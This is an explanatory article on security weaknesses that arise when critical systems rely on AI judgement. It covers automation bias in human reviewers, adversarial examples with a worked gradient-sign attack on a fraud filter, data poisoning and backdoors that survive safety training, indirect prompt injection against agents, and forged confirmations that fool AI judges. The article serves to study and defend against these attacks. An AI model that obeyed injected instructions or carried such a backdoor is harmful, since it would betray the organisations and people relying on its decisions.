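# Security vulnerabilities created by reliance on AI in critical systems

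## What changes when a model takes over a person's judgement

Reliance on artificial intelligence creates a security vulnerability when an organisation lets an AI model make a decision that used to depend on a person, and an outsider finds a way to influence the result. A model is a program that draws its behaviour from patterns in data rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Hospitals use models to read scans, banks to judge loan applications and payments, border agencies to compare faces with passports, and utilities to monitor their equipment. An outsider can influence these decisions by manipulating either the model or the person who checks its output.

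Marcus Comiter described the problem early, in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center. He named five areas open to attack, including the use of commercial AI for traditionally human tasks, as in automated identity screening and airport customs kiosks. Conventional intrusions mostly exploit a correctable mistake by a programmer or user. Comiter argued that a model can fail under attack even if its builders made no mistake and nobody tampered with its data, because the weakness lies in the way it learns.

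### Judgement, reliance and the attack surface

A critical system is one whose failure endangers lives, essential services or the financial system. Judgement is outsourced when an organisation leaves a decision that requires interpreting evidence wholly or largely to a model. A hospital that leaves the reading of scans to a model has outsourced that judgement, whether it trained the model itself or rents it from a supplier.

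Interpretation is the important part of that definition because it separates judgement from rule-bound tasks such as checking a sum. Anyone can repeat the procedure for adding the figures, so a second calculation exposes a false result. There is no such procedure for reading a scan or deciding whether a face matches a photograph. Competent people sometimes disagree, and the only way to test an answer is to make the judgement again. Many tasks combine rules and judgement, and software can make this hard to see. If a bank accepts every applicant whose face scores above 0.90 for similarity, comparing the score with the threshold is rule-bound, but the score is a judgement.

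Reliance means following a model's output, which is often sensible. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong and the person could have known. A doctor who accepts a model's wrong reading of a scan has not over-relied on the model if no colleague could have read the scan better.

The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or a decision. For ordinary software, these include network connections, passwords and flaws in the code. AI adds training data, the model itself and the material it interprets. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment commissioned by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, therefore maps vulnerabilities across an AI system's whole life and separates software flaws from those specific to AI.

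### The path of one decision

For example, a bank might let people open accounts through a phone app. The evidence is a picture of a passport and a short video of the applicant's face. A model compares the two and produces a similarity score. An employee looks at the doubtful applications. This employee is the human check, the person whose job is to review, correct or stop a model's decision. The action is opening the account, which allows money to move through it. Months later, the bank learns which accounts were fraudulent and uses that feedback in the next version of the model.

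An attacker can interfere at every stage. The applicant supplies the evidence, so a fraudster with a mask or a false video needs no access to the bank's computers. Someone with more access can corrupt the data from which the model learns. As the Belfer Center report points out, a trained model is also a file, which an intruder can alter or replace on its way from supplier to bank. The employee can be deceived, bribed or worn out. Comiter also describes attacks meant to cause so many false alarms that the operators lose faith in a system and switch it off. An intruder who controls the account software can bypass the judgement and open the account, but that danger exists with or without AI.

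Feedback is the least visible way for an attacker to influence a model. A fraudster who leaves accounts quiet until the bank has counted them as genuine puts false examples into the next model's training data. Feedback is also an unreliable way to detect tampering. *Outsourced Intelligence*, a blog essay of February 2026, describes a model that approves 87 per cent of applications in one quarter and 79 per cent in the next. The economy may have changed, or someone may have tampered with the model, and it is impossible to tell which from the figures alone. According to the essay, there was at that time no publicly confirmed case of a planted trigger in a credit or claims model in commercial use. That is one writer's reading of public reports, and since such tampering would be hard to recognise, the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

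### What the person supplied without being asked

Suppose a clerk in a branch used to do this work. Her formal job was to compare the face with the photograph, but she might also notice that this was the third applicant in a week from the same address. She would have been suspicious of a young man whose passport put his age at seventy, even if no checklist mentioned age. She could ask questions that the applicant had to answer on the spot. Her colleagues differed from her, so a trick that worked at one counter might fail at the next. She was also too slow, at twenty applications a day, to approve ten thousand false ones before somebody noticed.

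Budgets don't list these as security measures. The team that replaces the clerk with a model measures how well the model compares faces, and the model may well do that better than she did. The other protections she provided can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

How much human judgement is lost depends on the arrangement. Under advice, the model suggests a decision and a person decides every case. Under approval by exception, the model's output settles most cases and a person sees only those that the system flags. Under full automation, nobody checks the model's output before the system acts on it.

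| What the person supplied | Advice | Approval by exception | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Remains if the reviewer opens the whole file | Remains for flagged cases only | Gone, except for data that designers feed in |
| Sense of the implausible | Remains, but the suggestion can dull it | Remains for flagged cases only | Gone, except for rules that designers foresaw |
| Power to ask a question | Remains if time allows | Remains for flagged cases only | Gone, or reduced to scripted questions |
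| Variation between individuals | Shrinks, since all reviewers start from the same suggestion | Gone for unflagged cases | Gone where all cases go through one model |
| Slowness | Shrinks as workloads rise | Gone for unflagged cases | Gone, unless designers add limits |

Approval by exception can be riskier than its place in the middle column suggests. If the model's own confidence determines which cases are flagged for review, an attack that produces a confident wrong answer also keeps the case from the reviewer, so even an attentive reviewer can't catch the error.

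Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described that employee's position in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), long before such models existed. She argued that automating most of a job leaves the operator with whatever the designers could not automate, plus the exhausting task of monitoring the rest. The operator no longer practises the work but must step in on the rare occasions when it goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that such operators need more training than before, not less. An attacker makes their position worse because he can choose the moment, such as a night shift or a day when the queue is already long.

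### Why accuracy on ordinary cases says little about security

Suppliers usually describe a model by its accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. If a model is 99 per cent accurate on ten thousand of a bank's past applications, and future applications resemble those, the bank can expect about one error in a hundred. That figure is useful for planning, but it is an average over cases that turned up by chance. An attacker can search deliberately, and he needs only one input that he can produce and that the model gets wrong in his favour.

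A model that makes fewer errors on average can have a much worse worst case. One face-recognition model might err on one application in fifty, always because of poor lighting and in no predictable direction. Another might err on one in a thousand but accept any face when a certain pattern appears in the picture. If the pattern never occurs in the test, the second model's error rate looks twenty times better, but the model is far less secure because an attacker who knows the pattern can use it to be accepted.

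Comiter's explanation in the Belfer Center report runs along these lines. A model learns from a finite set of examples, while an attacker can invent variations without limit, and some of them will fall outside anything in the training data. His standard case is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it. A driver who has never seen a defaced stop sign still recognises it, because she knows what a stop sign is; the model has only learnt patterns of colour and shape, and a small, well-chosen change can break them. This establishes that weak points are likely to exist. It does not show that a given attacker can find one, produce it in the physical world and get it in front of the model, which is why the danger is easier to think about in separate parts:

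chance of harm = chance of reaching the model × chance of fooling it × chance that the human check misses it

The multiplication is valid only if each chance is conditional on the step before. This means using the chance of fooling the model once the attacker has reached it, and the chance that the reviewer misses the result once the model is wrong. Suppose an attacker reaches the model half the time, fools it in one out of five of those cases, and then gets past the reviewer in one out of ten. The chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Now suppose the bank moves from advice to approval by exception, and the reviewer never sees nine out of ten successful deceptions. Even if the reviewer catches all the others, the chance of harm rises to 9 per cent, although the model is as accurate as before.

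The number of times an attacker can try also matters. If a trick works once in a hundred tries, an attacker with 200 independent tries has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), compared with about 5 per cent for an attacker with five tries. A human clerk kept the number of tries small because she worked slowly and remembered the man who had come in the day before under another name.

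### How specialists rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. One of the risks was "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", which covers exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, development tools and hardware that lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or unsafe behaviour. It excludes the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks, which the experts rated separately. Of the experts, 103 claimed expertise in AI system security.

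Security vulnerabilities did not make the list of the five most severe risks, but the experts' estimates still imply an average probability of between 5 and 10 per cent that they will cause a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Under the same assumption, all 24 risks had a probability of at least 5 per cent, and only five, which did not include security vulnerabilities, stayed above 10 per cent. The experts judged finance and insurance highly vulnerable to this risk. One expected the attack surface to grow faster than the defences, with frequent substantial incidents and a small but plausible chance of catastrophe through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps and turbines. Another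 objected to the focus on models and said the vulnerability lies in the system around them.

These numbers are the experts' beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The experts chose their own fields, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The ratings are also hard to apply here because "overreliance and unsafe use" was a separate category, broad enough to include emotional dependence on chatbots. It ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns and only twentieth by severity. But over-reliance seldom causes a disaster alone. It raises the chance that someone else's attack gets past the human check, and a ranking that scores each risk separately cannot show their combined effect. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, comes closer to showing this when it describes many sectors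 as facing overlapping risks.

### Are people any harder to fool?

Human judgement has its own vulnerabilities, because people take bribes, give in to threats and get tired. *Outsourced Intelligence* mentions a finance worker in Hong Kong who transferred 25 million US dollars to fraudsters in 2024 after a video call with faked participants. The Belfer Center report begins its technical part with a human failure. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies set up inflatable tanks across the water from Calais, and according to Comiter, German reconnaissance took them for an invasion force. He also quotes the US National Institute of Justice on the errors people make from fatigue when they search through large numbers of images. Nobody can bribe a model, so a bank whose clerks sold approvals may well be safer after replacing them with one, though attackers can still bribe the people who maintain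 it.

A proven attack on a model does not show that the model is more vulnerable than the person it replaced. That requires comparing the old arrangement with the new one on the same task and against the same attacker. Comiter adds that nobody standing next to one of the tanks would have mistaken a painted balloon for several tons of metal. The reconnaissance officers were fooled because their work was already limited to matching shapes in aerial photographs, the part of their judgement that a model now takes over. They could not walk up and touch the tanks or ask anyone about them.

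When a model takes over a person's judgement, exposure to attack in a single case may only change form, with fatigue and corruption mattering less and altered inputs mattering more. Exposure grows when the attacker can rehearse and repeat the attack. Someone who obtains a copy of a model can test deceptions in private until one works, whereas each failed attempt on a clerk risks a call to the police. A deception that works on one copy will probably work on every identical copy, and an automatic filter raises no alarm about a case it wrongly passes. An attacker has nearly all of these advantages against a remote identity check, since he supplies the evidence himself and can often come back under another name. He has far fewer against a model that reads a sensor deep inside a turbine, because he must first reach the sensor or its signal.

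## How an attacker changes what a model decides

An attacker can change a model's decision by altering the input, corrupting the data the model learns from, or hiding instructions in text it reads. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these attacks evasion, data poisoning and prompt injection.

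Attacks differ in their aim and in how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker may want one particular wrong decision, such as an approved loan, or may want to make a system so unreliable that its owners switch it off. Other attacks extract private data without changing the model's decisions. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer can.

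### Altered inputs

Evasion requires control of the input, which outsiders such as a bank's applicants often have already. The difficulty lies in knowing what to change.

A model turns its input into a list of numbers and combines them into a score, using other numbers, called weights, that it acquired in training. During training, a program measures the model's error on each example with a quantity called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss would respond to a small increase in each weight, and adjusts the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can turn this calculation around. He leaves the weights as they are, works out how the loss responds to each number in the input, and changes the input so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

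x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Here x is the original input and x′ is the altered one, the adversarial example. The gradient has one slope for each number in x, calculated with the correct answer as the target. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 for upward and −1 for downward. The step size is ε (epsilon), so no number in the input changes by more than ε.

A hypothetical fraud filter uses two features, both on a scale from 0 to 1: the size of the payment (x₁) and the age of the account (x₂). The filter computes 4x₁ − 6x₂ and blocks the payment if the result is above zero. A fraudulent payment with x₁ = 0.60 and x₂ = 0.35 scores 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, so the filter blocks it. With logistic loss, the usual choice for a yes-or-no model, the slopes of the loss at this point are about −1.7 for x₁ and +2.6 for x₂, so their signs are −1 and +1. If ε is 0.05, the attacker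 lowers x₁ to 0.55 and raises x₂ to 0.40, which means a slightly smaller payment from a slightly older account. The altered payment scores 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2, so the filter lets it through.

Of the four ways to move both features by 0.05, only this one changes the answer. An attacker can find it directly from the gradient, which gives the harmful direction for each feature. The effects of these changes add up, so the total is larger when the input has more features. Suppose a linear model reads a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.005 in the direction of the gradient's sign moves the score by 0.005 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.05. Modern neural networks are not linear, but for small changes to the input, many behave enough like linear models for the method to work.

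A person looking at the altered picture notices little change and still recognises what it shows, but the model returns a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Some alterations still work after being printed and photographed. For example, a pattern on spectacle frames can mislead face recognition.

An attacker without access to a model's weights cannot calculate the gradient directly, but can estimate it by submitting many variants of an input and comparing the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the model returns a confidence score, the attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding. A bank that answers only "accepted" or "declined" withholds that information. The attacker can also prepare the attack on a separate model, because altered inputs that work on one model often work on others.

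### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence may stop every known attack and still fail against someone who knows how it works. Researchers therefore test each defence with adaptive attacks, which they design specifically for it. One popular approach was to make the gradient useless to attackers, for instance by adding a step to the model that has no meaningful gradient. The model still misjudged some inputs, and an attacker could find them by approximating the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Later, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks.

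Vassilev and colleagues found that three kinds of defence remained effective as of 2025. Adversarial training adds altered examples with their correct answers to the training data, which requires more computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing runs the model many times on the same input with different random noise and takes the most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes, but only for some inputs. Formal verification proves that no change within a given limit can alter the answer, but it requires too much computation for large networks. The guarantees cover only changes up to a stated size, so they don't protect against an applicant who submits an entirely different forged document.

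### Poisoned data

To poison a model, an attacker must add or change examples in its training data, but may not need access to the finished model. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives each account a risk score and flags those above a cutoff, set halfway between the average score of known genuine accounts and that of known fraudulent ones. If 900 genuine accounts average 20 and the fraudulent ones average 80, the cutoff is 50. An attacker then gets 100 accounts that score 80 labeled as genuine. This raises the genuine average to 26 and the cutoff to 53, so a fraudulent account that scores 52 now passes.

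Larger models learn more flexible decision boundaries, which lets an attacker who poisons the training data be more selective. Crude poisoning makes the model less accurate overall. In 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Its owners would have noticed the drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer in only a few chosen cases, so overall accuracy hardly changes.

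A backdoor is even harder to notice. Gu and colleagues demonstrated one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The trained model performed normally on clean images but chose that class whenever the patch appeared. A backdoor could produce the face-recognition model imagined earlier, which accepts any face with a certain pattern. To use it, the attacker must control some of the training data and later put the pattern in the model's input.

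An attacker can sometimes poison training data without controlling the labels. Some companies that detect malicious software collect files from the public and label them with antivirus programs. An attacker can submit carefully made files and let the company label them correctly. This "clean-label" poisoning usually takes more examples than attacks that control the labels, but it fits the way many organisations gather data. Developers of large language models gather theirs from the open web, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker could buy web domains on a published list of training sources and replace their content. Retraining gives attackers further chances, because operators of industrial plants often update their attack detectors with data from the running plant, which may include signals that an intruder has already falsified.

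Data cleaning works best when many of the examples are poisoned. Most methods look for examples that differ from the rest, so an attacker who uses a few inconspicuous ones has a good chance of getting past them. Vassilev and colleagues also recount that Khaddaj and colleagues showed that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. If every fraudulent application in the training data happens to come from one town, for example, the training program processes the town just as it would a planted trigger. Someone who knows where the examples came from may be able to tell the difference.

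### Why a language model follows instructions in its data

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, processes text as short pieces called tokens and writes by repeatedly adding a likely next token. When a bank uses such a model to summarise loan applications, the software joins the bank's instructions, the employee's request and the applicant's documents into one sequence. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of these systems to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel.

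The software can add markers to show where a document begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and the model processes them in the same calculation as everything else. Developers also train models to give priority to the owner's instructions, which makes them less likely to follow instructions in a document. But this priority is a learned tendency, with the same kind of weak points as the model's other learned patterns. Nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in an applicant's letter from influencing what the model does next.

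SQL injection, a similar flaw, caused trouble in databases for decades. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database treats the data as plain text whatever they contain. An equally strict separation is hard to build into a language model, because organisations use it to interpret what documents mean. An email asking for payment to a new account is both information about what the sender wants and an instruction, so the model has to interpret the request without carrying it out.

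In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model himself. Indirect injection is the greater danger when people rely on a model's judgement, because the attacker only has to control something the model will read later, such as a web page, an invoice or a CV. He doesn't need to know the model's gradients or weights, and he can write the attack in ordinary language. An employee who asks for a summary sees fluent text with nothing obviously wrong. Unless she reads the original document closely, she has no reason to suspect that its author influenced the summary. The damage can be greater if the model is an agent, meaning that software lets it act by itself, for example by sending emails or changing records. An agent also reads the results of its own actions, so each page it opens gives an attacker another chance to inject instructions.

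Prompt injection overlaps with poisoning when a model searches a collection of documents. A false dosage in a hospital's reference collection misleads the model, which treats it as fact. An instruction in the same collection can redirect the model to a different task. Fact-checking may catch the false dosage but may miss the instruction, because the instruction contains no factual claim.

### Stolen and replaced models

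An attacker who can write to the model file can replace the model with one that contains a backdoor. Often he does not need to break in, because many organisations start from a model that someone else trained. He can publish a useful model with a backdoor and wait for others to adopt it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that such backdoors can survive further training on the adopter's data and additional safety training.

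Stealing a model does not change its decisions, but it turns a black-box attack into a white-box one, because the thief can calculate gradients on the copy. Theft does not always require a sophisticated intrusion. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes a face-recognition service whose badly configured web server left its training data and code open to anyone.

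### Do real attackers use this mathematics?

Many security practitioners think the research has lost touch with what criminals do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. By their count, the detector marked about 9,000 samples as uncertain in July 2022; Vassilev and colleagues put the number at 4,600, including 100 adversarial examples. The vast majority of the samples were unlike anything in the training data. Attackers who had disguised their pages used old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

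In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied solely on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam defences, where models are only one part of a system with several layers. The first layers block attacks that involve many attempts, and attackers do not see the verdict immediately, which makes it harder for them to learn from their failures.

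However, the phishing data include only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so they leave out any that it misclassified with high confidence, which a good gradient attack can cause. An attack also enters the incident database only if somebody recognises it as one. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim.

Even if the claim is right, it concerns how attackers find weak points. A cropped logo that gets a phishing page past the detector is an adversarial example, because somebody altered the input on purpose and the model misjudged it. In the two-feature fraud filter, a criminal who tried all four combinations would find the one that works without knowing anything about gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly notes that an attacker could attack a malware detector by trying random changes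 and keeping the best one each time. That would usually take more attempts, so limits on attempts are valuable.

Which attacks are practical also depends on the setting. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) covers models that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders cannot normally see or query these models. Traffic also has to follow technical rules, so many changes that would fool the model would break the connection. The paper treats simple changes made without access to the model as the more practical threat.

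Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which resists adversarial examples but makes more errors on normal inputs. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on normal inputs. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model is the better choice only if its loss of accuracy on normal inputs is smaller than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. For example, if the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must be more than 94.05 per cent accurate. It may also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train. For most companies, Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures, such as restricting access and checking random samples of decisions.

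The result changes a great deal when a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. If it costs ten times as much, then under the same equation the robust model can lose about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy before it stops being worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of training. If it costs a hundred times as much, the model can lose almost 48 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help recover it. They also say their general advice does not apply to governments, banks or companies that supply models to others. These exceptions cover a good part of the critical systems discussed here, but not hospitals. The share of attacks is also unlikely to stay fixed. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model to become the easiest route as companies close off easier ones.

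A 2023 analysis rates evasion without full knowledge of the model as realistic and poisoning as unrealistic in most cases. It does not consider prompt injection, which requires so little skill that it fits the sceptics' picture of real attackers better than any other attack in the taxonomy. An organisation whose model reads documents from strangers therefore cannot take reassurance from the analysis.

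### When a fixed rule is easier to fool than a model

Replacing a model's judgment with a fixed rule removes the learned patterns an attacker could exploit, but the attacker can still try to fool the rule. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) tested the use of fixed rules in software that probes other systems for security holes and must decide after each probe whether it has found a real one. The system they examined treats a finding as fact if a fixed rule confirms it, but treats the verdict of an AI judge, a language model that assesses the evidence, as opinion. Someone who controls the probed system's response can try to forge a confirmation and send analysts after a hole that does not exist.

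In the first comparison, an attack borrowed from earlier research fooled the most vulnerable of five AI judges in 20 per cent of cases and three judges in none. It fooled the fixed rule in every case. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because it covered only ten cases and the rule dealt with a different kind of security hole from the one in the evidence. Because the rule had never confirmed any of the real findings, the attack showed only that someone could trigger the rule.

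Fujiyama and Shamim therefore tested a rule that did confirm findings in practice, which looks for sensitive data in a response that should have required a login. It failed when the attacker controlled 2 per cent of the response, compared with a median of 50 per cent for the AI judges. The table shows how often each arrangement confirmed findings that the system had labelled as real, and how often forgeries succeeded, averaged across attack sizes.

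| Who confirms the finding | Real findings confirmed | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original fixed rule | 100% | 97% |
| One AI judge (Gemma 2) | 97% | 29% |
| One AI judge (DeepSeek Coder V2) | 61% | 0% |
| Majority vote of six AI judges | 55% | 6% |
| Fixed rule, then the AI judges | 100% | 99% |
| Hardened rule | 18% | 0% |

Adding judges to the original rule made the results slightly worse, because the combination confirmed a finding if either the rule or the judge did. The DeepSeek judge had rejected every forgery, but those forgeries came from a fixed list. When Fujiyama and Shamim let the attacker search for a text that worked, the attack succeeded against this judge in 8 of 12 cases and against each of the other three judges tested in 8 or 9.

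The judges were small models that anyone can download, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial ones. Most of the evidence came from a single application, and the system's own rules determined which findings counted as real. Shamim also works for the company that develops the system, although the paper reports the system's defects openly.

The source of the decisive evidence best predicted whether an attacker could forge a confirmation. Of the system's 15 fixed rules, nine relied on material that the attacker could write, and Fujiyama and Shamim forged confirmations under all nine. The other six relied on something beyond the attacker's reach, such as a secret value generated by the tester, and all six resisted forgery. The hardened rule in the table uses this kind of evidence where it exists and otherwise requires two independent signs. It stopped the forgeries but missed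 most real findings because they produced only one sign. It also assumes that the attacker is a third party, because the owner of the probed system receives the tester's secret values along with the probe.

Fujiyama and Shamim recovered the missed findings by adding a third verdict, which sends unresolved cases to an analyst. No forgery succeeded and no real finding was missed. However, 97 per cent of the attacked cases went to the analyst, so an attacker can still fill the analyst's queue.

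## Why human reviewers miss wrong advice

Sending doubtful cases to a person protects an organisation only if that person notices when the model is wrong. People often fail to notice, even when they know enough to judge the case themselves. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, but much of the recent evidence comes from medicine.

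*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. A bank employee can make either error only on applications sent to her for review. She makes an error of commission if she approves a forged passport because the model scored it as a match, and an error of omission if she overlooks a clumsily altered photograph because the software did not highlight it.

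Automation bias is hard to measure because a doctor who repeats a model's mistake might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore have to measure how often doctors get the same cases wrong without the model, which some of the best-known experiments did not do.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

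| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 cases with misleading suggestions, an inexperienced reader rated two or three correctly, and a very experienced reader five or six. When the suggestions were correct, the three experience groups did almost equally well, so an organisation that looked only at ordinary performance would have had little reason to prefer the experienced readers.

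The experiment had no unaided readings, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Their ratings didn't affect any patients. Sánchez also points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would produce, though it isn't clear which way this distorts the result. Frequent mistakes give readers more chances to become suspicious, so a product that was nearly always right might have misled them more often when it was wrong.

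A smaller study of errors of omission did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71 per cent when working alone and 39 per cent when working with the AI. Because the same people read the same images both times, the difference is much better evidence of over-reliance. But the test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

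Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group with unmodified suggestions. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, which evidently did not fully protect them. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it did not test whether the training helped.

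Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals that compared correct and wrong advice with a baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. They write that correct advice increased the probability of a correct decision tenfold, but the original figure was probably an odds ratio, since a probability above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold. For someone who is right half the time, a tenfold increase in the odds means being right 91 per cent of the time.

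*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a simulation designed to distinguish doctors who copy an AI's wrong answer from those who make the same mistake independently. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctor did not see, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong answer without its influence.

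Doctors who could see an incorrect suggested diagnosis gave that diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57 per cent. Doctors who could not see it gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47, or 40 per cent. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to +37, so the study does not establish that showing the suggestion caused any extra errors. Most of the 29 matches might have occurred anyway, so the 57 per cent figure would have been misleading without a comparison.

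Doctors agreed with correct suggestions in 82 per cent of cases when they saw them and 64 per cent when they did not. Before any adjustment, showing the advice therefore raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong. If these differences are real, the doctors gave the assistant more weight without getting better at telling its good advice from its bad. They still benefited overall, because the advice was right more often than wrong. They included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 65 per cent without it. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but the adjudicators did not know which group each diagnosis came from.

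Reviewers also miss wrong advice when they believe it comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### What makes wrong advice harder to catch

Deferring to an accurate model is usually sensible, which is why the habit is hard to break. Suppose a model is right in 95 per cent of cases and a reviewer in 80 per cent, each case has two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. Only the model is right in 19 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.20) and only the reviewer in 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.80), so they disagree in 23 per cent. The model is right in 83 per cent of those disagreements, and a reviewer who always defers makes fewer mistakes than one who never does.

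Suppose an attacker submits altered inputs that cause the model to err 90 per cent of the time but don't affect the reviewer's own judgement. When the two disagree about one of these inputs, the reviewer is right 97 per cent of the time. The reviewer should now overrule the model instead of deferring to it, but has no way of knowing this. If only one case in a thousand is an attack, the model is still right in 82 per cent of all disagreements, so the reviewer's experience continues to favour deferring.

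Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target miss it much more often when targets are rare. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so each improvement in accuracy on ordinary cases may make reviewers more likely to miss the errors that remain.

Workload also affects how many errors reviewers miss. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to monitor an automated system in a flight simulator. When the volunteers also had to steer and manage fuel, they missed many more failures if the automation had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures efficiently in both conditions, so reliability alone had not made them careless. With other tasks to do, they had turned their attention from the reliable automation to more pressing work, as a hospital doctor or a fraud analyst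 with a long queue has good reason to do. Reviews that van Zyl cites also find more automation bias under time pressure.

The simulated consultations add little on this point. Cusacovich and colleagues examined whether doctors benefited less from the assistant after a busy two hours. The estimate suggested that they did but was inconclusive, and it concerned overall diagnostic accuracy rather than willingness to accept wrong advice.

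Liu and colleagues report that people also defer more when advice is difficult to verify. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram within seconds because it shows her where to look, but checking a written argument for a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making the diagnosis herself. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly. If it is right, outsourced judgement would be especially hard to supervise.

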